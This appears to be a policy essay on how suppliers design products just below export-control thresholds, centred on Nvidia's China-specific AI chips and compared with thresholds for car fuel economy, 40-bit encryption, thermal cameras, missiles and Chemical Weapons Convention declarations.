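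An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company was following "the government's clear guidelines" and working to offer compliant products (*US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*, 2023). A year earlier, Nvidia had told a reporter that the A800 chip met the government's "clear test" (Data Center Knowledge, *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*).

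BIS had the legal power to act the next day by sending a letter. In practice it took much longer:

| Product | First public appearance | Control that caught it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | Rule of October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | Rule of October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | November 2023 | Letter of April 2025 | 17 months |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | Apparently the letters of April 2025 | 3 months |

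The Economist's *Picking losers* called the threat "bombastic" because the first of these repairs had taken a full year. The government took even longer to restrict the H20, and Raimondo had left office by then.

She blamed part of the problem on BIS's $200 million budget, which she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets. According to Tom's Hardware, she acknowledged that chip companies had traditionally been free to design products just below a cut-off. She proposed a continuing dialogue in which government engineers would explain which capabilities they wanted to deny China, and companies would design with that goal in mind.

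Nine days after the warning, she sounded more conciliatory. In an interview reported in The Fiji Times' *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China*, she said Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China because most would be for commercial use. She objected only to selling the most powerful chips, which would allow China to train frontier models. She also said that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had recently asked her to tell the company the rules and promised to work with her.

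### Is designing to a published line evasion?

Officials have often treated designing around a threshold as evasion. When the 2023 rule came out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would shut off ways to "evade our restrictions", and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the changes were needed to "close loopholes". The head of Cerebras, a rival chip company, called Nvidia's conduct un-American.

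Nvidia argues in its defence that a threshold defines what companies may sell as well as what they may not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose and published the numbers, and could have chosen lower ones. If a company can comply with a rule and still be accused of evading it, nobody can tell from the rule what is allowed, and companies that want to cooperate have to guess what officials would dislike. BIS made a related point in 2023. When a commenter suggested that good corporate compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, it replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

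Nvidia has the better legal case. BIS responded to the A800 with a new rule and to the H20 with a letter, and neither penalised earlier sales. Whether Nvidia nonetheless defeated the rule's purpose depends on which of the two chips is considered.

BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI models. The A800 complied with the wording of the controls but kept much of the capability BIS was trying to deny. The H20, by contrast, is bad at training. BIS had said that its 2023 parameters were meant "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled", so the H20 was largely consistent with their purpose as well as their wording. It was better at inference, which became a bigger concern for officials later.

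Calling both the A800 and the H20 evasion hides a difference that matters to rule-writers. BIS had measured the wrong thing in the rule that the A800 was designed around, a mistake that better engineers at the agency might have prevented. The measurement in the rule that the H20 was designed around worked reasonably well for the stated goal, but the goal turned out to be too narrow or changed. To prevent that problem, officials would have had to decide in 2023 whether they also wanted to limit China's capacity to run AI models.

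Raimondo's proposed dialogue might have helped with both, but it relies on a company giving up lawful sales because of an official's description of the government's goals. A competitor that takes a narrower view of those goals would get the sales. Companies are more likely to cooperate if the same expectation binds all of them, and the usual way to bind them all is to publish a rule.

### From a fixed line to priced and conditional access

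In July 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume shipments of the H20 and MI308, three months after restricting them. In August President Trump said the two companies would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in exchange for export approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

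This arrangement had an uncertain legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. That August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15 per cent or more of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. In December, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company had some licences and was prepared to pay.

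For the H200, the government found a different way to collect its share, through an import duty that avoids formally taxing the export. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and the January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the US to test them before export to China, so they have to enter the US first. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on certain AI chips, exempting those that stay in the US for uses such as data centres and research.

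The tariff has its own thresholds, which Mondaq (2026) lists as two ranges: a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, and a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. The H200 falls in the first range and AMD's MI325X in the second. An H200 with its memory slowed by 7 per cent, to 4,464 GB/s, would apparently avoid the tariff and still be eligible for case-by-case review. This is less attractive than earlier redesigns because applicants have to explain any changes to a chip's specifications, and officials who dislike the explanation can refuse the licence.

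The tariff is only one of the terms. According to Mondaq, an exporter also has to:

- certify that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau is less than half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the US;
- certify that there is enough supply in the US, that American customers will not face delays, and that the exports will not use foundry capacity needed for similar or better chips for them;
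- confirm that the sale isn't for a prohibited military use and that no prohibited party will get remote access;
- submit the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers, and identify users in China, Russia and several other countries;
- describe the physical security at the place where the chips will be installed.

The volume cap addresses a weakness of every earlier rule, which is that a per-chip threshold limits the performance of each chip but not the number a buyer can order. If the cap applies to each product separately, a company that has shipped a million H200s to American users can send fewer than 500,000 to China. Slowing the chips down would let it send more of them, but no more total TPP. However, the limit grows with American sales, which have no obvious connection to how much computing power in China would be dangerous.

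The 25 per cent charge has even less to do with security. It may reduce how many chips Chinese companies buy, but it doesn't change what they can do with them. It also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. Nvidia and AMD, which support the exports, say that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, but this argument doesn't depend on whether the government takes a share.

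Under a fixed threshold, suppliers had to redesign any chip that exceeded it, but they knew in advance that they could sell the new version. Under the new approach, Nvidia can apply to sell an H200 without redesigning it, but it can't know in advance whether officials will approve the sale.

### What the government approved

Licensing decisions for individual companies are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Mast used his powers as committee chair to publish the data for applications by Nvidia and AMD. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. Some applications for the rest may still have been pending rather than refused.

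The approvals include 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba and Tencent, and a similar number for ByteDance. AMD got approval to sell about 75,000 chips to subsidiaries of both Tencent and ByteDance, and 75,000 to the ride-hailing company Didi. Officials were probably limiting how many chips each seller could sell to each buyer, since the same number comes up so often.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) names four buyers that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military: Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000, which together make up 272,000, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this astonishing and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department answered that the January 2026 rule had added significant security requirements.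 Arora's *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (2026) reports that Nvidia described its approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes".

The approved chips would add a great deal to China's computing power, though most had apparently not arrived. If each is at least as fast as an H200, they can do as much arithmetic as 5.9 million H20s. By May 2026 about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

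These numbers can't show whether the conditions worked. The few shipments could be due to strict terms, the price, Chinese import policy or Nvidia's own decisions. The data do show how much depends on the officials who apply the policy, since BIS could have approved 100,000 chips or 3 million under the same rule.

### Limiting the total instead of the chip

The November 2026 rule sets the licence threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies at a total of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s or H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

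Using more, slower chips does not get around an aggregate limit, as long as the rule covers those chips. A data centre could reach a total TPP of 12 million with 750 H100s or with about 2,500 chips just below a TPP of 4,800. The obvious workaround is to divide the chips among several sites. BIS therefore counts capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Enforcing this is harder than checking a data sheet, because someone has to find out who is using the chips and which sites work together.

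DeepSeek's training run used 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the limit. A company that stayed within the limit could in theory complete the same run in about five months instead of less than two. The limit restricts how much computing power a company can use at once, but a company can still do a large amount of work given enough time.

### Proposals to take the choice away from BIS

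Some members of Congress have tried to limit BIS's freedom to change the threshold. After H20 sales resumed in July 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, proposed replacing the fixed performance limit with a moving one. As Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) describes the proposal, exported chips should be only slightly better than the best chip that China can produce in quantity. American companies could then compete with Chinese ones without giving Chinese buyers much that they couldn't get at home.

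Such a standard would not need a new rule each time Chinese chips improved. But officials would need reliable estimates of what Chinese factories can make and how many working chips they produce, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide or exaggerate both. Officials would also have to choose which properties to compare. The H20 beats Chinese chips much more clearly on memory than on arithmetic, so that choice would decide whether it passed. Nvidia could still design chips to meet the resulting threshold.

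A Senate bill introduced in December 2025 would instead freeze the threshold. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, it would bar officials for at least 30 months from licensing chips more powerful than those already permitted, and require them to give Congress 30 days' notice of rule changes. Mast's bill, which his committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026, would set two thresholds in law. Chips above the lower one would need a licence, and chips above the higher one could not go to countries of concern. Congress could also block individual licences. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post claiming it would handicap the president in dealing with China.

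A threshold set in statute gives suppliers more certainty and protects the control from a president who wants to trade it away, but it takes longer to repair. BIS needed eleven months to respond to the A800, and Congress would probably have needed longer.

### What moving lines cost suppliers

Nvidia said in a filing that the August 2022 letter put about $400 million of expected quarterly sales at risk, depending partly on whether Chinese customers refused its "alternative product offerings" (Converge Digest, 2022). These may have been slower chips that Nvidia already sold, but the company was clearly planning to keep its customers by offering them other products.

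The 2025 letters cost suppliers much more. Nvidia first expected H20 charges of up to $5.5 billion, but the final figure was $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. That was about 10 per cent of the $44.1 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported for the quarter, and almost as much as the quarter's H20 sales. AMD recorded about $800 million in charges in the following quarter, mainly for the MI308. This was also about 10 per cent of its revenue.

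The losses were so large partly because the companies had made these chips for one market. An analyst quoted by Mobile World Live thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell the H20 elsewhere because of the chip's low computing speed. He was mostly right, but Nvidia sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China in the next quarter, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge.

These losses could discourage redesigns, since companies have less reason to make a redesigned chip if they expect BIS to restrict it before they have sold their stock. But they didn't stop Nvidia from designing the RTX Pro 6000D a few months later, followed by the RTX Pro 5500, which it can also sell elsewhere. Sudden changes also hurt suppliers that had stayed well within the published rules, and give companies less reason to ask BIS what it wants before designing a chip.

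## Checking the pattern against earlier controls

Nvidia's cut-down chips are mostly one company's response to one set of rules, which isn't much to generalise from. Economists have found similar behaviour among carmakers, where there are far more products to count. Older export controls also let us follow, over a longer period, what happens after suppliers design products around a threshold.

### What a notch does

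A notch is a rule, such as an export ban that starts at a threshold, under which a tiny change in a product or in what someone does causes a large jump in cost. A kink is milder. An income tax that takes 20 per cent of earnings up to $50,000 and 30 per cent of anything above that has a kink at $50,000, where the tax on an extra dollar rises from 20 cents to 30. If the government instead charged everyone who earned $50,000 or more an additional $5,000, it would create a notch, and nobody would want to earn $50,001.

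Suppose a government scores machines for performance and bans exports of any that score 100 or more. Each supplier makes one model and sells the same version everywhere. Losing its exports would cost a supplier $20 million in profit. Each point it takes off its machine's score costs it $1 million, because customers pay less for a slower machine.

| Original score | Cost of cutting to 99 | Cost of the export ban | What the supplier does |
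|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | None needed | None | Leaves the model alone |
| 105 | $6 million | $20 million | Cuts to 99 |
| 115 | $16 million | $20 million | Cuts to 99 |
| 125 | $26 million | $20 million | Stays at 125 and stops exporting |
| 140 | $41 million | $20 million | Stays at 140 and stops exporting |

The two costs are equal at a score of 119, so suppliers bring models scoring 100–118 down to 99 and leave those at 120 or more unchanged. If there were originally ten models at each score, there are now 200 at 99 and none from 100 to 118.

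Economists call this pile-up bunching. To measure it, they count the products at each score, ignore the scores near the threshold, and draw a smooth curve through the rest. In this example the curve predicts ten models at 99, so the other 190 must have moved there because of the rule. Researchers who know the size of the loss can also use the width of the gap to work out what each point is worth. The supplier at 119 would have to give up 20 points to avoid a $20 million loss, so each point is worth about $1 million. Kleven notes in *Bunching* (2016) that economists developed this approach to study taxes and have since used it in many other fields.

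In real data, some suppliers can't hit the target exactly and others don't react at all. Anagol, Davids and Lockwood allowed for such frictions in their study of South African tax records. Their simulations suggest that when frictions spread the bunching out, standard methods may understate how strongly people respond. So a small cluster of products below a threshold doesn't prove that the rule had little influence on what suppliers wanted to do.

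### Carmakers and the tenth of a mile

In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) looked for bunching around the thresholds in two American fuel-economy policies. One was the Gas Guzzler Tax on passenger cars that use a lot of petrol. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4, and it rises in steps to $7,700 for cars rated below 12.5. The other was the fuel-economy label on new cars, which rounds ratings to whole numbers, so 29.5 appears as 30 and 29.4 as 29.

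The method requires ratings with decimals. There is no engineering reason for a car to end up at 22.5 more often than at 22.4, so if carmakers ignored the steps, the two ratings would be about equally common. A surplus just above the steps shows that carmakers were aiming for them. Sallee and Slemrod found such a surplus for both the tax and the labels, and concluded that carmakers were "precisely manipulating" their ratings to just qualify for better treatment.

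The Chevrolet Corvette is a well-known example. From 1989, models with a manual gearbox had a device that, in gentle driving, made the driver shift straight from first gear to fourth. This raised the car's rating in the official fuel-economy test and helped it avoid the US gas-guzzler tax. Owners who disliked the device could disable it with a cheap plug.

The tax can reward a small fuel saving more than a large one. Over 150,000 miles, a car rated at 22.5 mpg uses about 30 gallons less than one rated at 22.4, and its maker or buyer saves $1,000 in tax. Improving a car from 21.5 to 22.4 mpg saves about 280 gallons but no tax. A carmaker might therefore spend $900 per car to save 30 gallons and ignore a cheaper change that would save nine times as much. Sallee and Slemrod conclude that notches are an inefficient substitute for smooth policies, partly because they induce some actions whose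 costs to society exceed their benefits.

#### Why cars are better evidence, and where the comparison breaks down

Carmakers sell hundreds of models a year with ratings spread fairly evenly over a wide range, so a researcher can estimate what the distribution would look like without the tax. There are too few AI chips to do this. The case that Nvidia designed its nine cut-down products to the thresholds depends instead on its own statements, the timing and the specifications.

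The car study is a poor guide to how deeply a supplier will cut performance, though. In its numerical example, products well above the line stay there. The H100 has more than six times the TPP that the 2023 rule allowed an ordinary single-die chip, yet Nvidia still made a version that passed. It could do this because it kept selling the full H100 elsewhere, so the cut reduced the chip's value only in China, where the alternative was to sell almost nothing. A supplier that can make a separate version for each market may cut very deeply, and this will leave no gap above the line because the full version is still on sale.

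Missiles also differ from cars in the harm they do. Burning a gallon of petrol does about the same damage in any car, so a regulator can tax each gallon instead of setting a threshold. Officials can't easily do that with missiles. They can make the threshold less abrupt by adding a step between free sale and refusal, such as a notification or a case-by-case review, but designers may then aim for the lowest step, as Nvidia did with the H20.

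### Encryption with 40-bit keys

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. Anyone without the key can try every possible key until the message becomes readable, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally refused to let companies export software with keys longer than 40 bits.

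A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests 10 million keys a second can test them all in 31 hours. Testing every 64-bit key would take it about 58,000 years.

Officials clearly expected companies to design products to the 40-bit key limit, and hoped they would. In 1992 they agreed with the software industry on a quick export procedure for mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and it could read the messages of foreign customers who used 40-bit software.

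The limit also left customers exposed to anyone else with enough computers. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key used by the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines. Customers of Lotus Notes, a popular program for email and shared documents, lost confidence in the export version.

Lotus negotiated a compromise. Kaufman (1996), in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, describes how it worked in the International Edition of Notes:

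1. The program picks a random 64-bit key for the message.
2. It encrypts 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government and attaches the result to the message. Only the government has the matching private key.
3. An ordinary eavesdropper has to search all 64 bits.
4. The US government can recover the 24 bits and only has to search the remaining 40.

Since a user might try to delete the attached part, the recipient's copy of Notes checks for it and refuses to decrypt a message without it. Kaufman concedes that software can't prevent tampering entirely, but removing the attached part would require changing the program at both ends.

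The government and Lotus had in effect replaced key length as the control parameter. Officials had used it as a proxy for what they cared about, which was how much work the US government would have to do to read a message. The compromise kept that work equivalent to breaking a 40-bit key, but made reading a message about 17 million times harder for everyone else. The government clearly approved the product, since it supplied the key.

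Lotus cooperated reluctantly. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Kaufman (1998) told a mailing list that reading messages from the export version was "somewhere between easy and trivial" for the US government, depending on how one felt about breaking 40-bit keys. Lotus had announced the arrangement publicly, but it caused a scandal in Sweden in 1997, when a newspaper reported that members of parliament and tax officials were using the program.

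The limit also affected Americans. To let the two editions work together, Notes used the longest key that both ends supported, so an American could get weaker protection when connecting to a foreign colleague than to one in the United States. Some other programs kept their export modes long after the limit ended, and in 2015 researchers found that this left many websites and browsers open to attack.

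For several years the control achieved much of what the government wanted. Kaufman, who opposed it, admitted that no encryption system had come into mass use worldwide and that most communication was still unencrypted. But foreign companies could sell stronger products, and a 40-bit key got easier to break with every new generation of computers. The US largely gave up the limit in 2000. According to *US export regulation changes*, Notes customers no longer had to choose among six kits of different strength, and the strong edition was available almost everywhere outside seven prohibited countries.

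### Thermal cameras at nine frames a second

A thermal camera makes a picture from heat. Builders use it to find leaks in insulation and firefighters use it to see through smoke, but soldiers can use it to aim at night. Export controls on these cameras depend partly on the frame rate, the number of pictures the camera takes each second, measured in hertz (Hz).

Export guidance from the US Department of Energy puts uncooled thermal video cameras that run at 9 Hz or less in a lower entry on the control list. They can be exported without a licence except to a few countries that the US listed as supporting terrorism. Many manufacturers sell the same model in a fast and a slow version. In *As far as 30 fps vs. 9 fps video rates are concerned*, the American camera maker FLIR, whose fast cameras run at up to 60 Hz, says it does this because of the licence exemption.

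When BIS revised the camera rules in the Federal Register (2009), it explained that a camera with a higher frame rate generally captures more detail about a moving object's path. At 9 Hz, a car driving at 50 km/h moves about 1.5 metres between pictures, compared with half a metre at 30 Hz. This makes little difference to someone inspecting a roof but a lot to someone tracking a vehicle. BIS did not explain in that rule why the threshold was 9 Hz rather than, say, 8 or 12.

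The 2009 rule shows that BIS accepted the slow cameras as a separate product and wanted them to stay slow. It introduced a licence requirement for software that could raise a camera's frame rate above 9 Hz, because a buyer could otherwise import a slow camera freely and turn it into a fast one. BIS also added the slow cameras to a list of goods that need a licence for certain military uses in China.

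Later rules extended the check on military buyers. By 2024, slow cameras for a military user needed a licence even if that user belonged to a close ally, until BIS's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* dropped that requirement. Combining a frame-rate threshold with a check on the buyer makes sense because frame rate separates most civilian work from most military work, and the check covers armies that would still have a use for a slow camera.

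BIS used another threshold in 2009 to relax the controls. Cameras faster than 9 Hz could go to 36 countries without a licence if they ran at 60 Hz or less and had no more than 111,000 elements, the sensor's equivalent of pixels. Exporters had to report these sales twice a year, and the relaxation didn't cover cameras that a buyer would build into another civil product. A standard sensor of 384 by 288 elements has 110,592, 0.4 per cent below the limit. BIS probably chose the limit to include that sensor, much as it later set a ceiling just above AMD's MI325X. A product can therefore be very close to a threshold because officials set the threshold to fit the product.

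Foreign competition has weakened the camera control. BIS already cited the growing number of foreign suppliers in 2009. Chinese manufacturers now sell thermal cameras that run at 25 or 50 Hz, and China isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which uses the same 9 Hz threshold. A buyer who wants a faster camera can often get one without a BIS license.

### Missiles that stop short of 300 km

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal understanding among 35 states. Its partners rarely export missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and they decide case by case on missiles with that range but a lighter payload. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) describes the 500 kg and 300 km figures as the regime's definition of a nuclear-capable missile. In 1992 the partners widened the regime's aim to include chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter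 than a nuclear warhead.

Two missiles show how suppliers have responded:

- **Iskander-E** is the export version of a Russian ballistic missile. Its published range is 280 km and its payload 480 kg, just below both thresholds. The version for Russia's own forces reaches about 500 km. Russia has sold the export version to Armenia and Algeria.
- **BrahMos** is a cruise missile that Russia and India developed together. For years its published range was 290 km. The warhead weighs 300 kg or less, so a longer range would have led to case-by-case review and not to the near-ban.

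India joined the MTCR in June 2016 and, less than nine months later, tested a BrahMos with a range of about 450 km. The short gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that the original design had room for a longer range. India's accession, often given as the reason for the change, probably made Russia more willing to help, but it didn't alter what the MTCR guidelines allowed. The guidelines don't distinguish between exports to partners and to other countries, and membership gives no right to another partner's technology. India has kept to the shorter range for exports. The Philippines ordered the 290 km version in 2022 and received the first missiles in 2024.

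The rule-writers left each government to decide whether to allow sales of such missiles. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that missiles below the range and payload thresholds are not MTCR-controlled. But the partners agreed to apply a strong presumption of denial to any missile, on the list or not, that the exporting government believes the buyer wants for weapons of mass destruction. Their main concern therefore included a 280 km missile for a country with a nuclear programme, but not a 290 km anti-ship missile with an ordinary warhead.

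The MTCR's control list also accounts for some redesigns. In the 1980s Iraq roughly doubled the range of its Soviet Scud missiles by fitting lighter warheads and carrying more fuel. The list therefore requires officials to consider whether a buyer could trade payload for range. It also defines range as the maximum distance the design can fly with full tanks, regardless of operational restrictions, so a supplier can't get a 500 km missile under the threshold by promising that software will limit it to 290 km. This is stricter than the US chip rule, which relies on the speed the manufacturer claims.

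A missile's range is much harder to check than a camera's frame rate. An official can measure a frame rate in minutes, but few governments will let a foreign inspector test-fire their missiles. The MTCR has no common system of verification, so the other partners largely have to take Russia's word that the Iskander-E can't fly farther than its stated range.

The same threshold also covered products that the US later thought it should export. Large reconnaissance drones can carry 500 kg for well over 300 km, but they fly slowly and make poor substitutes for missiles. In 2020, after failing to get the other partners to agree, the US announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h as if they belonged to the less restricted category. It added speed as a criterion because range and payload didn't distinguish drones from cruise missiles.

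### When a product at the line is what the rule-writer wanted

How close a product comes to a threshold is a poor test of whether it defeats the rule. The size of the cut can mislead as well:

| Product | Full version | Version below the line | Share kept | What the buyer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes before the compromise | 64-bit keys | 40-bit keys | 63% | Nearly all protection from the US government |
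| BrahMos | About 450 km | 290 km | 64% | Every target beyond 290 km, and none closer |
| A800 | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 67% | Little training capability, after skilled software work |
| Thermal camera | 30 Hz | 9 Hz | 30% | Much of the ability to follow fast objects, but little for still ones |

Three of these products kept about two thirds of their original specification on the controlled parameter. This drastically weakened the encryption key, because each bit removed halves the work of breaking it, but a chip with two thirds of its interconnect bandwidth kept most of the capability BIS wanted to deny. A rule-writer has to know how the dangerous use depends on the parameter before setting a threshold.

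It also matters whether the buyer can make up for what the product lacks. DeepSeek made up for the H800's slow links by rewriting its software and changing its model. A buyer who needs 30 pictures a second can't recover the ones a slower camera never took, so BIS mainly had to stop people from speeding up the camera. Iraq's engineers extended the Scud's short range, and the MTCR's range and payload rules account for such changes.

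A threshold that works at first can stop working when technology or the market changes. Faster computers made 40-bit keys useless to honest customers, and foreign competition reduced the value of the camera limit, although the products below both thresholds stayed the same.

Officials knew what product the encryption and camera rules would permit, but not what BIS's first chip rule would. They had agreed on an export procedure for 40-bit software, and the control list described the slow camera. BIS could have worked out the permitted chip in October 2022, because its rule allowed any computing speed if the chip's links were slow enough. It could have asked its engineers how well a few thousand H100s with slower links would train a model.

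## Running a declaration system: chemical firms under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Most of the thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention determine what a supplier has to report, whereas those for chips, cameras and missiles help determine what a supplier may sell without a licence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet, and making even a few grams for that purpose would break it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, calls this the "general-purpose criterion". An engineer can't get around the ban by changing a product's specification, because the ban depends on what the chemical is for.

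The monitoring system does need thresholds. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants in the early 1990s, and inspectors could never visit them all regularly. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into four groups:

- **Schedule 1** covers weapons agents and their closest ingredients. Few companies handle them, and much stricter rules apply.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with some commercial uses. Part A contains toxic chemicals and part B contains precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals. Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent, is in part B.
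- **Schedule 3** covers toxic chemicals and precursors that industry makes in large quantities.
- **Other organic chemicals** covers most remaining carbon compounds. The treaty monitors them mainly because a plant that can make them might also be able to make weapons.

### From the storeroom to the inspector

A company has to work out for itself whether it has anything to report. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme for Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a handbook for companies, breaks this into steps, which look roughly like this:

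1. **Identify the chemical.** The company lists everything on the site, using stock records and delivery notes. Trade names vary, so it also looks up each chemical's registry number.
2. **Find its schedule.** Some entries describe whole families of chemicals, so a chemical can be covered even if the list doesn't name it.
3. **Check the activity.** For Schedule 2, making, processing and using up a chemical all count. For Schedule 3, a plant has to declare only production. A company that buys a Schedule 3 chemical from a domestic supplier and uses it up has nothing to report.
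4. **Check the concentration.** Weak mixtures of scheduled chemicals are often exempt.
5. **Add up the year's quantity.** Only the scheduled chemical counts, so 400 tonnes of a mixture that is 65 per cent scheduled chemical counts as 260 tonnes.
6. **File a declaration.** The company sends it to its national authority, the government office responsible for the treaty. The government passes the data to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspecting body in The Hague.
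7. **Prepare for inspectors.** The company keeps the records behind its figures, because inspectors may ask to see them.

According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013, revised 2022), governments must report the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end. For Schedules 2 and 3, they must also report planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins, and any additional plans at least five days before the work starts.

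| Chemicals | What counts | Declare above, per year | Inspection possible above | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2A: all others | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
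| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes in total at the site | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives don't have to declare them as other organic chemicals.

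### A fictional ink factory

Suppose Harbour Inks, a fictional company in England, blends thiodiglycol into ink at two plants on the same site. Blending counts as processing because the thiodiglycol doesn't turn into another chemical.

Both plants have to count the thiodiglycol they use, even though the finished ink contains only 8 per cent. Mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B chemical such as thiodiglycol are exempt, but the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) apply that limit to the concentration "at any point in the operation". The first plant starts with a 60 per cent mixture and the second with the pure solvent, so both exceed the limit.

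The first plant uses 9 tonnes of its mixture, which contains 5.4 tonnes of thiodiglycol. The second uses 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol. The site's total is 9.4 tonnes, so Harbour Inks has to file a declaration but isn't liable to a routine inspection. If it used another 0.7 tonnes, the site could be routinely inspected.

On the British form, Harbour Inks has to give quantities, describe each plant, explain what the solvent is for, and name the British companies it bought the chemical from or sold it to. The UK government uses these names to find other companies that may have to declare. Failing to return the form on time without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offence, as is knowingly giving false information.

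An inspection starts with a briefing from the company. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a Bureau of Industry and Security web page for American companies, inspectors then check that the declaration is accurate, the work is commercial, there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals. The Bureau also handles these companies' declarations.

If Harbour Inks cut its use to 0.8 tonnes the following year, it would still have to make a declaration, because a Schedule 2 site must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years. In Britain, companies below the threshold also have to give the government basic figures for the national total.

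### What crossing the line costs

Harbour Inks loses some of an employee's time but no sales when it crosses the 1-tonne threshold, whereas Nvidia may lose the Chinese market for a chip that crosses a threshold in 3A090.

Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, about 170 of them at plants making other organic chemicals. More than 4,000 such plants were liable to inspection, so each had roughly a 4 per cent chance of a visit in a given year. If an inspection costs a plant $50,000 in staff time and disruption, the expected cost is $2,000 a year. A plant that earns $400 profit per tonne would then gain from giving up at most 5 tonnes of production to avoid that risk. It might cut back to 200 tonnes if it would otherwise make 203, but not if it would otherwise make 250.

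The $50,000 and $400 are invented figures, and real costs vary widely between companies. But the figures would have to be wrong by a huge factor before a plant would accept a cut close to the 85 per cent that Nvidia made to the H100's arithmetic speed.

The Office of Technology Assessment expected the paperwork to add little to what large companies already did, but to be a greater burden for small ones. Many American companies worried more about trade secrets than about the forms, and a company with a valuable secret process might pay far more than $50,000 to keep foreign inspectors out.

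### How the industry came to support the treaty

The American chemical industry hadn't always supported chemical disarmament. Part of it made chemical weapons during the First World War and then successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use in war. The United States didn't ratify the protocol until 1975.

The Office of Technology Assessment traces the change largely to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange showed chemical companies how much military work could hurt their reputations. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity, began supporting negotiations for a global ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no weapons sales to lose. They also expected to get a better treaty by helping to write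 it, and knew that opposing a ban would look bad.

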